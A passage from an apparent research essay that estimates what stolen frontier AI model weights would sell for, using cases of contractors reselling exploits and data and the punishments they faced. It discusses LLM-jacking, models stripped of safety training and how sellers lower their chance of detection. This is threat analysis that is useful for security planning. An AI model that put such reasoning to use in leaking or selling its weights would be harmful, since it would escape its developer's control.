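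The prosecutors also alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into computers on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. A contractor like this could offer a second copy of the weights to another office of its own government instead of a foreign buyer, which would probably anger the first office less. But bureaus of the same government can tell each other what they have bought, and they may see no reason for the state to pay twice.

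### Selling the weights back to the developer

TeamPCP offered to sell Mistral's files back to Mistral, the buyer with the most to lose from their release. A developer is in some ways the ideal customer for stolen weights, because it already knows what the model can do and can check a fragment of the file against its own copy. Arrow's paradox doesn't arise because the buyer already has the information.

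The threat to release the files for free also makes most sense as pressure on the victim. Other buyers have a reason to wait out the week and download them for nothing, unless they want exclusive access.

The developer can only buy a promise, though, because the contractor may keep another copy and its patron presumably has one too. Suppose the developer would pay $50 million to be certain that the model doesn't spread, and thinks a payment would lower the chance of it spreading from 90% to 60%. The promise is then worth at most $15 million. That's still far more than the asking prices for stolen code, but under the break-even rule, with L at $10 million, a $15 million sale only pays if q is below 60%.

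And q could easily be higher than that. The developer may call the police or announce the theft, and a patron that hears someone is selling the weights back to the developer will first suspect the contractor it hired. In 2025 criminals demanded $20 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to keep quiet about stolen customer data. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. An AI developer could do the same, which would give everyone who knew about the theft a reason to turn the contractor in. American sanctions also cover several Chinese hacking contractors, so a US developer that paid one of them might be breaking the law.

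### A guess of $100 million

Banerjee suggests that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights. Even the low end of that range is 4,000 times what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code and more than 1,300 times i-Soon's highest price for an inbox. Banerjee calls the post hastily written and gives no calculation, so the number is best read as a guess about how much a rich government might value the weights.

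Banerjee also doubts the figure, partly because a buyer couldn't make money by running the model as a public service. That doesn't seem important for a state, since an intelligence agency that wants a model for spying or hacking doesn't need subscribers.

Banerjee's other two reasons are that the lead over open-weight models is small and that weights reveal little about training. These are stronger, particularly because Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy. Those countries have their own laboratories, which would want the training methods more than a finished model, and they can already use models close to the frontier. A government with no AI industry would gain more from the weights but is less likely to have the computers to run them.

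### Development cost and resale price

One argument for the $100 million figure is based on training costs. RAND's 2024 report cited $78 million for GPT-4, and a government might pay a similar amount for a better model.

The trouble is that the developer's spending doesn't determine what the model is worth to anyone else. The contractor never paid it, and can make another copy for almost nothing. The buyer has no reason to reimburse it. A sensible buyer compares the stolen model with the next best thing it could use:

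highest price = value of the stolen model − value of the best substitute

If a criminal group expects to make $2 million with a stolen model and $1.8 million with a free one, after the costs of getting and running each but before any purchase price, it will pay at most $200,000 for the stolen model. That limit is the same whether the model cost $50 million or $5 billion to train.

Development cost matters to a buyer who would otherwise train an equally good model, because the stolen copy saves that expense. But the buyer saves only what they would have spent themselves. A buyer a year or two behind can usually train such a model for less than the original developer spent, by using published methods and other models' outputs.

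Much of an AI company's value also lies in its staff, customers and data centres, which a buyer of its stolen code doesn't get. Investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion in September 2026, according to press coverage collected in Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*, nearly a million times what TeamPCP had asked for the code in May.

The security company CrowdSec (2026) made this argument after learning in September that its private code had leaked in May. Its product depends on a large network of users, which the code can't reproduce, and most of the code had changed significantly in those four months. CrowdSec has an interest in playing down the damage, but its reasoning seems right. The reasoning applies less well to model weights, because they are a finished product. A stolen model would therefore probably sell for more than stolen code does, though nobody can say how much more.

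### Substitutes

For most buyers, the best substitute for stolen weights is a free open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

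Mistral is a good example of how fast free alternatives arrive. Less than six months after TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for some of Mistral's code, anyone could download the company's best model for free. Mistral announced that model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6 as its most capable so far. It has one trillion parameters, and the company called it competitive with the strongest open models in the world and the best of them for some work in cybersecurity, finance and law. It became available for download on October 29, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

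Buyers who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can also get one for free, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models with their safety training removed.

The lag limits how long a stolen model is worth paying for. If a frontier model earns a buyer $1 million a month more than the best free one would, and the lag is three months, the copy is worth up to $3 million on the day the model is released and up to $1 million two months later. For a buyer who cares mainly about hacking, a lag of six months would raise those figures to $6 million and $4 million. These estimates assume that the advantage stays constant until the free models catch up. It would probably shrink gradually, which would make the true figures lower.

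The gap might also be larger than it looks, because developers can tune a model to do well on standard tests. A free model could match a closed one on benchmarks and still be worse at long or unusual tasks. The gap could widen if the leading open-weight developers, most of which are Chinese, stopped publishing their best models, and that could raise the price of stolen weights.

Instead of buying stolen weights, AI firms can use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs. Stolen weights would be better for distillation because a firm that had them could query the model without limit or risk of losing its accounts, and could see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which developers usually hide. But a firm that already gets much of the benefit through ordinary accounts will pay only for what the weights add.

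Criminals can spend even less by using somebody else's account. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Le fléau cyber prend de l'ampleur et deux scénarios se distinguent*, describes a trade called LLM-jacking, in which hackers resell stolen AI accounts at cut prices or quietly take over a company's cloud servers. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, warned about its growth in late September. A stolen account gives access to the newest models, and the user doesn't need any hardware.

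The developer can read requests made through an account, the model may refuse them, and the account may stop working at any time. Free models avoid all three problems but are less capable. Stolen weights are clearly better than both only for a buyer who needs the highest capability without monitoring or refusals. Spy agencies and the more ambitious hacking groups fit that description, but someone who wants cheap help writing phishing emails doesn't.

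### Models that escape the cap

These substitutes lower the price of an unreleased model much less. Nobody can buy an account for it or distil it through a public service, and free models will take longer to match it. If open models take three months to catch up with a public release, a model stolen four months before its release gives the buyer about seven months' advantage. If each month is worth $1 million, the buyer gains about $7 million, compared with $3 million for a model stolen on the day of its release.

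The monthly advantage may also be much larger. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast and that OpenAI uses only internally. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same amount and might overtake countries that had been ahead. A price of $100 million no longer seems absurd for such a model. Banerjee adds that an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research might be worth far less.

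A seller can also prove possession of an unreleased model more easily. If the model isn't on any public service and can do things that no public model can, a demonstration is hard to fake, although the seller might have secret access to the developer's computers rather than the file.

Models released only to selected customers are an intermediate case. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. They could use the model but did not get its weights. If outsiders can sometimes do this, buyers have a cheaper substitute for the stolen weights of a model that selected customers can reach over the internet than for those of a model that never leaves the developer's offices.

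The seller can get the higher price only for a limited time, and doesn't control how long. Banerjee expects that a developer whose unreleased model was stolen and turned up on a rival service would respond by releasing its best model. In the example above, an immediate release would cut the buyer's advantage from seven months to three. A buyer who fears this will offer less.

A group called Cyberleek recently said it would publish a playable copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* before the game's release if a cryptocurrency it had created reached a total value of $30 million (Kicevski, 2026, *CyberLeek Threatens to Leak the Full GTA 6 Build*). The coin crashed and the leaker gave up about a month before the game was due out, according to GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar wins without doing anything as Cyberleek retreats after meme coin crashes*. Fans only had to wait for the game, but a government that fears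 a rival will get a new model first may not be willing to wait, so this failure is better evidence about selling to the public than about selling to states.

### Price ranges for three buyers

The table gives rough price ranges for one copy of a frontier model, assuming the buyer can run it and believes it is real.

| Buyer | Model already on public sale | Unreleased model | What the range rests on |
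|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | $0 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $2 million | Evidence for the public model, though only from asking prices for code and access; a guess for the unreleased one |
| Rival AI firm | $0 to $5 million | $1 million to $30 million | Guesses |
| State | $100,000 to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million or more | Some indirect evidence for the public model; a guess for the unreleased one |

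The upper limit of $100,000 for criminals is close to the highest price that TeamPCP asked in these cases, and the group doesn't seem to have received it. Many criminals would pay nothing, because a free model or a stolen account does what they need. But an unreleased model that was exceptionally good at hacking could be worth far more to a group that collects large ransoms.

The figures for AI firms are the least certain in the table. A firm that spends $10 million a month on development would save $30 million if learning from a stolen model cut three months of work. But it would have to hide the source of the improvement, and a lawsuit or sanctions could easily cost it more than it saved. Firms that can distil a public model with much less risk have little reason to buy a stolen one.

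A state's lower figure for a public model is above i-Soon's price for an inbox because a frontier model should be worth more than one person's email. Governments and their brokers also sometimes pay millions for a useful tool, as they have for exploits. The upper figure comes from another substitute, a theft by the state itself. RAND put the budget of an OC4 operation, the level of many state-sponsored groups, at up to $10 million. If a contractor stole the model at that level, a capable state might expect to do the same, and would not pay much more than its own attempt would cost.

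However, an attempt to steal the weights can fail, and it takes time. A state that expects to need four attempts at $10 million each might pay $40 million for a stolen copy instead, and more if the model will soon be obsolete. The price could pass $100 million if the model speeds up AI research and the buyer has no realistic chance of stealing it, or if several states bid against each other. A contractor would still have to find such a buyer without its patron learning of it, and a contractor that has only worked for its own government may know nobody to ask except criminals.

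## Court records of contractors who sold on the side

A contractor doesn't always need contacts abroad to find a foreign buyer, because some buyers advertise. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, publishes the prices it offers for exploits. It paid more than $1 million to Peter Williams, an employee of the American defence contractor L3Harris Trenchant who rose to general manager. His case is the best documented of these because he pleaded guilty. American prosecutors have also accused three hackers, two Chinese and one Russian, of profiting on the side while working for their governments, but none has stood trial.

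### Peter Williams's contracts

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris, finds software flaws and writes exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It sells tools and doesn't break into networks on a state's orders. But Williams, much like an employee of a hacking firm that holds stolen weights, could copy valuable files meant only for government customers. In October 2025 he admitted to stealing at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

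In April 2022, Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor, wrote to Operation Zero and agreed to sell one exploit for about $240,000. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), from the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, takes these details from court documents. In September 2023, the broker announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. He sold the last item for $500,000 in June 2025. The eight contracts totaled more than $4 million in promised payments, so the other five items averaged roughly $250,000 each.

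Williams received much less, about $1.3 million. The broker made an upfront payment once it had confirmed that an exploit worked, then further payments if the exploit kept working. One contract also included $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. For the last item, Williams was due $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000, and the FBI confronted him before the final one. The $1.3 million counts only upfront payments, so he may have received more. If it is close to the full amount, he collected about a third of what the contracts promised. A contractor who used the full contract price as S in the break-even rule would greatly overestimate what it stood to gain.

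Williams had to send the code before he got paid. This let the buyer check it first, which is one way around Arrow's paradox. But Williams had to trust a broker he could hardly sue. The broker had a good reason to pay, since Williams had more exploits to sell. A buyer would have less reason to pay a contractor with only one stolen model. The contractor could promise to steal the next version, but the buyer may doubt that it can. Later payments would also be harder to collect, because the weights keep working without the seller's help, while an exploit may need repair after a software update.

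### How the FBI caught him

Trenchant went two and a half years without noticing. In October 2024 the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code, and Trenchant confirmed that someone outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products. Williams, who had become general manager that month, oversaw the company's inquiry. It concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, but that a former employee had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay disconnected.

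In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer by video call, and the company later fired the developer. Colleagues told the developer that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He called himself "a scapegoat" and said he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Prosecutors later said that Williams had stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's own thefts.

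Noticing the leak took 30 months, and the company then blamed the wrong person. The definition of q also separates noticing a leak from identifying its source. A government that discovers a leak of stolen weights could easily make the same mistake if it asks its contractor to investigate. The contractor's owner might be the seller, and would then have a strong motive to blame an employee.

Before sending the exploits to the broker, Williams removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. But on August 6, 2025, FBI agents showed him evidence from the deals. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, it included receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence that he had used anonymous email accounts. How the FBI obtained it isn't public. A patron might likewise identify a seller of weights through a payment or a buyer's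 records, even if every copy of the model is identical.

A would-be buyer can also turn the seller in. Insurance Journal (2025) mentions a 2018 case in which a former employee of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it. Israeli prosecutors accused him of asking for $50 million in cryptocurrency and said the person he approached had told NSO. He apparently never got paid, so his high asking price is very weak evidence of what buyers would pay. The case is more useful as a warning about contacting strangers, a risk Williams avoided by going to a professional broker whose business depended on sellers like him.

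### What the sales cost him

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery.

They also wanted $35 million in restitution. That figure seems to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much to Trenchant. The court cancelled a closed hearing on the losses scheduled for May 2026 and ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employer and its parent company. Zero Day reports that he owes $11.3 million in restitution, including the $1.3 million in his plea agreement. He is known to have received less than 4% of the loss he estimated, another sign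 that a thief may sell goods for far less than they are worth to their owner.

These figures give a rough estimate of L, the contractor's loss if caught. Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so 87 months without that salary would cost him about $5.6 million. Adding the $10 million order, most of which he may never be able to pay, brings L to about $15.6 million. The table applies the break-even rule to the whole series of sales and assumes that a caught seller forfeits the proceeds.

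| What he expected to collect | Selling pays if q is below: he never pays the $10 million | Selling pays if q is below: he pays it in full |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | 19% | 8% |
| $4 million | 42% | 20% |

These thresholds are too high, because L leaves out the value Williams put on his freedom, family and later career. Still, someone who expected the full $4 million and thought he would probably not be caught might have judged the sales worthwhile. Williams had some reason for confidence. His "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network let him see its activity logs, and from October 2024 he oversaw the search for the culprit.

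The sale in June 2025 is harder to explain, because Williams knew that the FBI was investigating and delivered the code only days before an interview with its agents. His seven earlier sales may have already put him at such risk of being caught that another added little. Suppose he had collected $1 million, put L at $5.6 million and thought he had a 30% chance of being caught. If a further $500,000 sale raised that chance to 32%, he would still expect to lose overall, but by about $208,000 less. He may also have thought that the fired developer would go on taking the blame. A patron that lets a contractor know it is under suspicion, but doesn't cut off its access to the files, may therefore fail to stop further sales.

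High pay didn't stop Williams either. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, well above the $1.3 million he is known to have made from the broker. He had also been with the company and its predecessor for about six years when he started selling, so he would not have been among the new workers Akerlof and Katz advise watching most closely.

Prosecutors said that Williams wanted "more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels", and that he spent more than $715,000 on luxury vacations. Williams, his wife and his brother described depression, exhaustion and financial pressure. Both explanations could be true, and a patron would have trouble spotting either from a salary.

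His lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Williams sold only the ones he thought "least likely to create harm". The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell them to a government. A defense lawyer has an obvious reason to say this, but a broker does make it easier for a seller not to think about the final user. In the earlier formula, this makes G, the personal satisfaction term, less negative. A contractor with some loyalty to its government might likewise sell weights to a broker even if it would refuse to deal with a rival intelligence agency.

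### Where the exploits went next

Prosecutors called the buyer only "Company 3" in court, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on the broker and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports, but didn't name that customer.

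It also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang, and accused him of assisting Zelenyuk, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. If that is right, selling to a broker with government customers may also give criminals access to the goods.

Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote and sold to Operation Zero being used by a South Korean broker. After noticing this, he sold the Russians at least one more exploit. That made sense for him, because the new exploit was a different product and its price didn't depend on how widely the old one had spread. There is no sign that he sold any item to more than one buyer, which fits the theory of Ali and colleagues. Someone with a single set of weights would not have seven other new products to sell.

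Some of Trenchant's work may have travelled much further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a toolkit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones, which Google saw in three sets of hands during 2025:

- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it in highly targeted operations.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users.
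- At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put the full kit on a large number of fake finance websites and used it to steal cryptocurrency.

Google couldn't tell how the kit had spread, though it thought the pattern suggested an active market for second-hand exploits.

Reporters have linked Coruna to Williams, but the link is unproven. For it to hold, Trenchant must have built the kit, Williams must have stolen it, and Operation Zero must have supplied it, directly or through others, to the Russian group. On the first point, two former employees told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Rocky Cole of the phone security company iVerify also said that the code resembled tools publicly attributed to the US government,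 in a Wired article quoted by Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

There is no public evidence for the other two steps. Prosecutors have described the stolen goods only as Items 1 to 8, without saying what software the items attacked. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) likewise separates the kit's possible American origin from what is certain about Williams's sales.

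The kit could have spread in other ways. The surveillance company or its customer might have passed it on, or someone might have collected the code while it was in use, as Google did. Coruna shows that an expensive tool can move from careful spies to ordinary thieves in less than a year, but we can't conclude from it that a contractor's sale was the cause.

### Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai

In March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, two Chinese hackers who allegedly worked with others to break into networks and sell the data they stole. The alleged victims included technology companies, defence contractors, think tanks and universities. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* quotes the Justice Department as saying that "only some" of the hackers' customers had ties to the Chinese government and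 military.

Zhou is the majority owner of a Shanghai security company that has employed Yin. According to the US Treasury, Zhou has brokered stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. He allegedly sold some of Yin's data through i-Soon, the contractor that charged Chinese ministries up to $75,000 per inbox. No prices for the pair's own sales seem to be public. *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), a statement by the US Navy's investigative service (NCIS), puts the damage to victims at millions of dollars but gives no sale prices.

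The Treasury also said that in 2020 Zhou appeared to be working from a list of intelligence targets that "almost certainly" came from the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services. The list included telecommunications data, border crossing records and information about people in religious research. If both accusations are correct, Zhou took orders from the state and also ran a wider business in stolen data. He would then be much better placed than Williams to find buyers for stolen weights, because he would already have customers inside and outside the government.

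The public accusations don't establish whether the contractors sold outsiders anything that the state had asked for, which would be the closest parallel to reselling weights. The Justice Department said that Chinese contract hackers often broke into networks indiscriminately, then sold third parties the material that the government didn't want. A government might not mind such sales, because it would lose nothing by them, but it would almost always want frontier weights. These sales are a better parallel for a contractor that comes across a model while looking for something else and finds that its usual government customer can't run it or won't pay for it.

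American officials say Yin and Zhou are still at large in China. The US has seized internet domains and server accounts that they allegedly used, and the State Department has offered rewards of up to $2 million for information about each of them. These measures may reduce their business and limit their foreign travel, but they don't show whether a Chinese agency considers the outside sales a betrayal.

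### Alexsey Belan

A US indictment unsealed in March 2017 accused Alexsey Belan, a Russian hacker, of breaking into Yahoo with support from two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Belan was already one of the FBI's most wanted cybercriminals. Police in Europe had arrested him in 2013 at America's request, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Prosecutors alleged that the FSB officers recruited him instead of arresting him.

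The intruders allegedly stole information about at least 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014 and used it to read the email of people who interested the FSB, including journalists, officials and company employees. Belan allegedly found several ways to make money from the same access:

- He searched users' email for credit card and gift card numbers.
- He redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic so that he would earn commissions.
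- He took contact lists from at least 30 million accounts to use for spam.

Belan's total earnings are not public. Of the four men charged, only Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada, has appeared in an American court. He pleaded guilty and admitted breaking into email accounts for the FSB officers, so the court did not rule on the allegations about Belan's private business.

Belan allegedly used the stolen Yahoo data himself, and prosecutors didn't accuse him of selling the database to another buyer. Using the data required no customer and didn't give a rival government the same intelligence. A contractor could similarly profit from a stolen model by using it to write phishing emails or find exploits, while avoiding most of the problems of a sale. The patron might still object, because Belan's alleged spam and gift card theft could have led Yahoo to discover the intrusion that the FSB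 was relying on.

The indictment also alleged that the FSB officers gave Belan information about the service's hacking investigations and its methods of identifying hackers. They presumably wanted to protect him from other police forces and other parts of the FSB because he was useful to them. The same information could help a contractor deceive its patron. If the allegation is true, closeness to a government can lower q as well as raise it.

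### From exploits and data to model weights

Exploits are the most similar of these goods to model weights, since both are secret files that a state might buy to use against its rivals. The differences between them affect both the sale price and the chance of being caught.

| | Exploit | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small. One add-on module for Coruna was about 257 kilobytes | About 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model |
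| Hardware the buyer needs | An ordinary computer | Costly specialised servers for the largest models |
| What ends its usefulness | A patch, on devices that install it | Better or cheaper models |
| What its use exposes | Targets and security companies may capture the code | Outsiders see at most the model's answers |
| Further income for the seller | Repairs, support and new exploits | Newer models, if the seller can steal them |

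The size of model weights is only a small obstacle to selling them. Williams copied Trenchant's code to a portable hard drive, then sent it to Russia over the internet. Two terabytes of weights would take about two days to send over a 100-megabit connection. The buyer's hardware is a greater obstacle, because a broker like Operation Zero can test an exploit on a phone but would need access to a large server to test a frontier model. Many of the broker's customers couldn't use the model either.

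A patch reduces an exploit's value but doesn't always eliminate it. Google first saw the Coruna kit in February 2025, more than a year after Apple had fixed the browser flaw it exploited. The criminals were still using that exploit at the end of 2025, presumably against people who hadn't updated their phones. An AI developer can't patch a stolen copy, so weights might keep working for longer than an exploit, even if free models end their resale value sooner.

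A patron is also less likely to notice a sale of weights if the buyer uses them in secret. An exploit has to reach the target's device, where a security company may find it, while a foreign agency can run a model inside its own buildings without sending the file anywhere. If the buyer keeps quiet, a patron may have to learn of the sale from a spy, an informer or a payment record. Discovery is more likely if the buyer resells the weights. In Williams's case, Trenchant became alarmed after its code had reached a broker, and Williams had no control over where the broker offered it.

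These comparisons include only people who were caught or whom American investigators could name. Someone who sold once, quietly, to a careful buyer would probably appear in no court record. If each sale carries a 5% risk of exposure, as in the earlier example, eight sales carry a risk of about 34%. The records therefore overrepresent repeat sellers like Williams, and perhaps reckless ones too, which makes them a poor guide to how often a contractor would get away with a single sale of weights.

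Court records are also a poor guide to how many contractors sell on the side. Williams's thefts shocked the industry, but milder forms of such selling were already familiar there. Zero Day notes that other people who developed hacking tools for NATO governments had sold to countries outside the alliance, though these were generally independent researchers selling their own work to friendly states such as Israel or the United Arab Emirates. Court records don't count the people who had access to valuable files and never sold any, so the handful of cases that prove such sales happen can't provide a rate.

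Williams's case is also the only one of these in which the seller's own government customer investigated and prosecuted him. The United States charged Yin, Zhou and Belan, who allegedly served rival governments, because their alleged victims were American. Those governments may have approved of the private business, ignored it or never found out about it.

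## Recorded punishments by governments that hire hackers

There is no public sign that China has punished Yin or Zhou for their private business, or that Russia has punished Belan. But both countries have given long prison sentences to people convicted of passing secrets to foreigners, and China has executed at least one. Reselling stolen weights falls between these cases. The contractor's government may not object to the crime itself, because the weights came from a foreign company, but if it paid for the theft, it may regard them as its own secret. L, the contractor's loss if caught, depends heavily on which view the government takes.

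### Private crime against foreigners

Russia tolerates hackers under an unwritten bargain, according to DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024). The hackers mainly attack foreigners, avoid undermining the Kremlin's foreign policy, and help when the government asks. Those who keep to the bargain often receive light punishments. Russian courts gave suspended sentences to some members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*.

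Attacking only foreigners doesn't always protect cybercriminals from arrest. In October 2024 Russian investigators said they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a related payment service. The United States had sanctioned Cryptex for money laundering about a week earlier. Russia largely left alone the senior members of Conti, a ransomware gang that had shared information with Russian intelligence. Recorded Future suggests that Conti, unlike the money launderers, was useful to the spy agencies. A contractor able to steal frontier weights would be very useful, so the government that hired it might overlook a lot of misconduct.

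American prosecutors described a similar arrangement in China when they charged members of APT41, a hacking group, in 2020. According to an indictment published by the US Department of Justice, a defendant named Jiang told an associate in 2012 to stop touching "domestic stuff". The two agreed that Jiang's ties to the Ministry of State Security protected him, even from the police. He expected this protection to last "unless something very big happens", according to court papers quoted in NTD's *US Charges 5 Chinese Nationals for Hacking Into More Than 100 Companies*. John Hultquist said in The Nation (Thailand)'s *U.S. accuses China of harboring hackers who targeted video game firms* that the group's private crimes seem to have begun before its government work. If so, the ministry may have known about those crimes when it hired the group, and may have offered protection partly in return for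 the work.

Some Iranian hackers seem to have been less sure of their government's tolerance. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), an advisory published with the FBI and a Defense Department centre, describes a group linked to the Iranian state that also sold ransomware gangs access to victims' networks for a share of the ransoms. According to SC Magazine, the hackers hid their nationality from the gangs and seemed worried that their government might be monitoring their cryptocurrency payments. Their case resembles a resale of weights more closely than APT41's crimes do, because they were selling to outsiders, apparently behind their government's back. But worrying about their government didn't stop them, and nobody has reported what punishment they feared.

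### Selling the state's own secrets

In March 2025 China's Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced to death a former assistant engineer at a research institute, identified only as Liu, for selling state secrets after he resigned. Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025) retells the ministry's account.

Liu believed that the institute had unfairly denied him a promotion. According to The Star's *China says ex-engineer to be executed for spying* (2025), he copied a large number of classified files before resigning, intending to use them for revenge or to blackmail his superiors. He then joined an investment firm, borrowed heavily to trade shares and lost the money. He offered the files to a foreign intelligence agency only after these losses, and included a catalogue of what he had. The agency obtained some of them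 very cheaply and stopped replying. Within months he was travelling through several countries looking for another buyer, while the Chinese authorities gathered evidence from his communications with foreign agencies.

Liu's case illustrates the option value of a copy. He had no plan to sell the copy when he made it, but his debts later made a sale worth more to him. A patron that checks on its contractors only while they work for it would miss someone like him. The foreign agency's behaviour also supports the earlier point that a seller of stolen information can't make the buyer pay.

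Huang Yu's case lasted much longer. *Man sentenced to death for leaking State secrets* (Ma, 2016) reports that Huang worked for an encryption research institute in Sichuan from 1997 to 2004. In 2002, after learning that the institute planned to dismiss him for poor work, he contacted a foreign spy agency online. It paid him $10,000 for three documents and promised $5,000 a month for more. By his arrest in 2011, he had handed over more than 150,000 items for more than $700,000 in total, or less than $5 each.

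He ran out of documents after leaving the institute and turned to his wife and brother-in-law, who also handled state secrets. His frequent travel and unexplained wealth eventually gave him away, according to SowetanLIVE's *Chinese man sentenced to death for leaking state secrets* (2016). A court sentenced his wife to five years in prison and his brother-in-law to three for negligently disclosing secrets. A contractor who cares about relatives or colleagues might therefore put L well above the value of its own freedom. South China Morning Post's *China reveals it executed scientist for spying in 2016* notes that the material he sold included secret algorithms and source code, which makes the case more relevant to weights than most spy stories.

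Other sellers of Chinese secrets have received prison terms, so execution is far from certain even after a conviction. Ma mentions Tang, who got 15 years for spying on a local military command for about $31,000, and Shen, an executive who got 17 years for giving foreign companies confidential information about bids for a nuclear power project. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *China* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the ministry revealed a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for Zhang, a former official convicted of espionage. Chinese courts usually commute such sentences to life imprisonment.

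In Russia's best-known case, a Moscow military court convicted two men of treason in February 2019, reportedly for passing information from an FSB inquiry into the businessman Pavel Vrublevsky to an American analyst. The court sentenced Sergei Mikhailov, a senior cyber officer in the FSB, to 22 years in prison and Ruslan Stoyanov, an investigator at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, to 14. The trial was secret, and the Associated Press (2019) called the basis for the charges "murky". Both men maintained their innocence.

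The fines were trivial, about $6,100 for Mikhailov and $2,300 for Stoyanov, according to Meduza's *Russian military court sentences two former cybersecurity officials* (2019). Sources told a Russian newspaper that the men were promised $10 million for the files, but the charges omitted this because investigators couldn't verify it, according to Meduza's *Sources tell Russian newspaper that FSB agents leaked secret data* (2018). We can therefore learn a lot from the case about how Russia may punish disclosure, but almost nothing about what a seller can earn.

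Disclosure may not have been the real reason for the prosecution either. Researchers in Russia and the United States thought Moscow meant the arrests as a signal after Washington accused it of interfering in the 2016 election, according to Reuters' *Russia Sentences Cyber Experts to Long Jail Terms for Treason* (2019). KrebsOnSecurity thinks the most likely explanation is Vrublevsky's long-running grudge. In a letter from prison, Stoyanov blamed security generals and cybercriminals whose business he had threatened, according to The Moscow Times' *Arrested Kaspersky Labs Cybercrimes Chief Says Russia Trades Hackers Immunity* (2017).

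Fortune (2017) reports that Vrublevsky made his allegations seven years before prosecutors brought the charges. Stolen weights might be worthless a year after a contractor sells them, but the patron could still use the sale against the contractor much later, if the two fall out or politics changes.

American prosecutors accused a third man arrested in the same case, the FSB officer Dmitry Dokuchaev, of being one of the two officers who supported Belan in the Yahoo break-in. Russia isn't known to have punished him for anything to do with Yahoo, but it sentenced him to six years for treason after he pleaded guilty. It released him in May 2021, less than four and a half years after his arrest.

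Heads of private companies aren't exempt. In July 2023 a Russian court sentenced Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the security company Group-IB, to 14 years for treason. According to a Bloomberg report cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), he had allegedly told the United States about a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. None of these Russians was a contractor reselling stolen goods, and the alleged recipients were all American, so Russia may punish a contractor less harshly for selling to a friendlier country.

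### Chinese state data for a dollar

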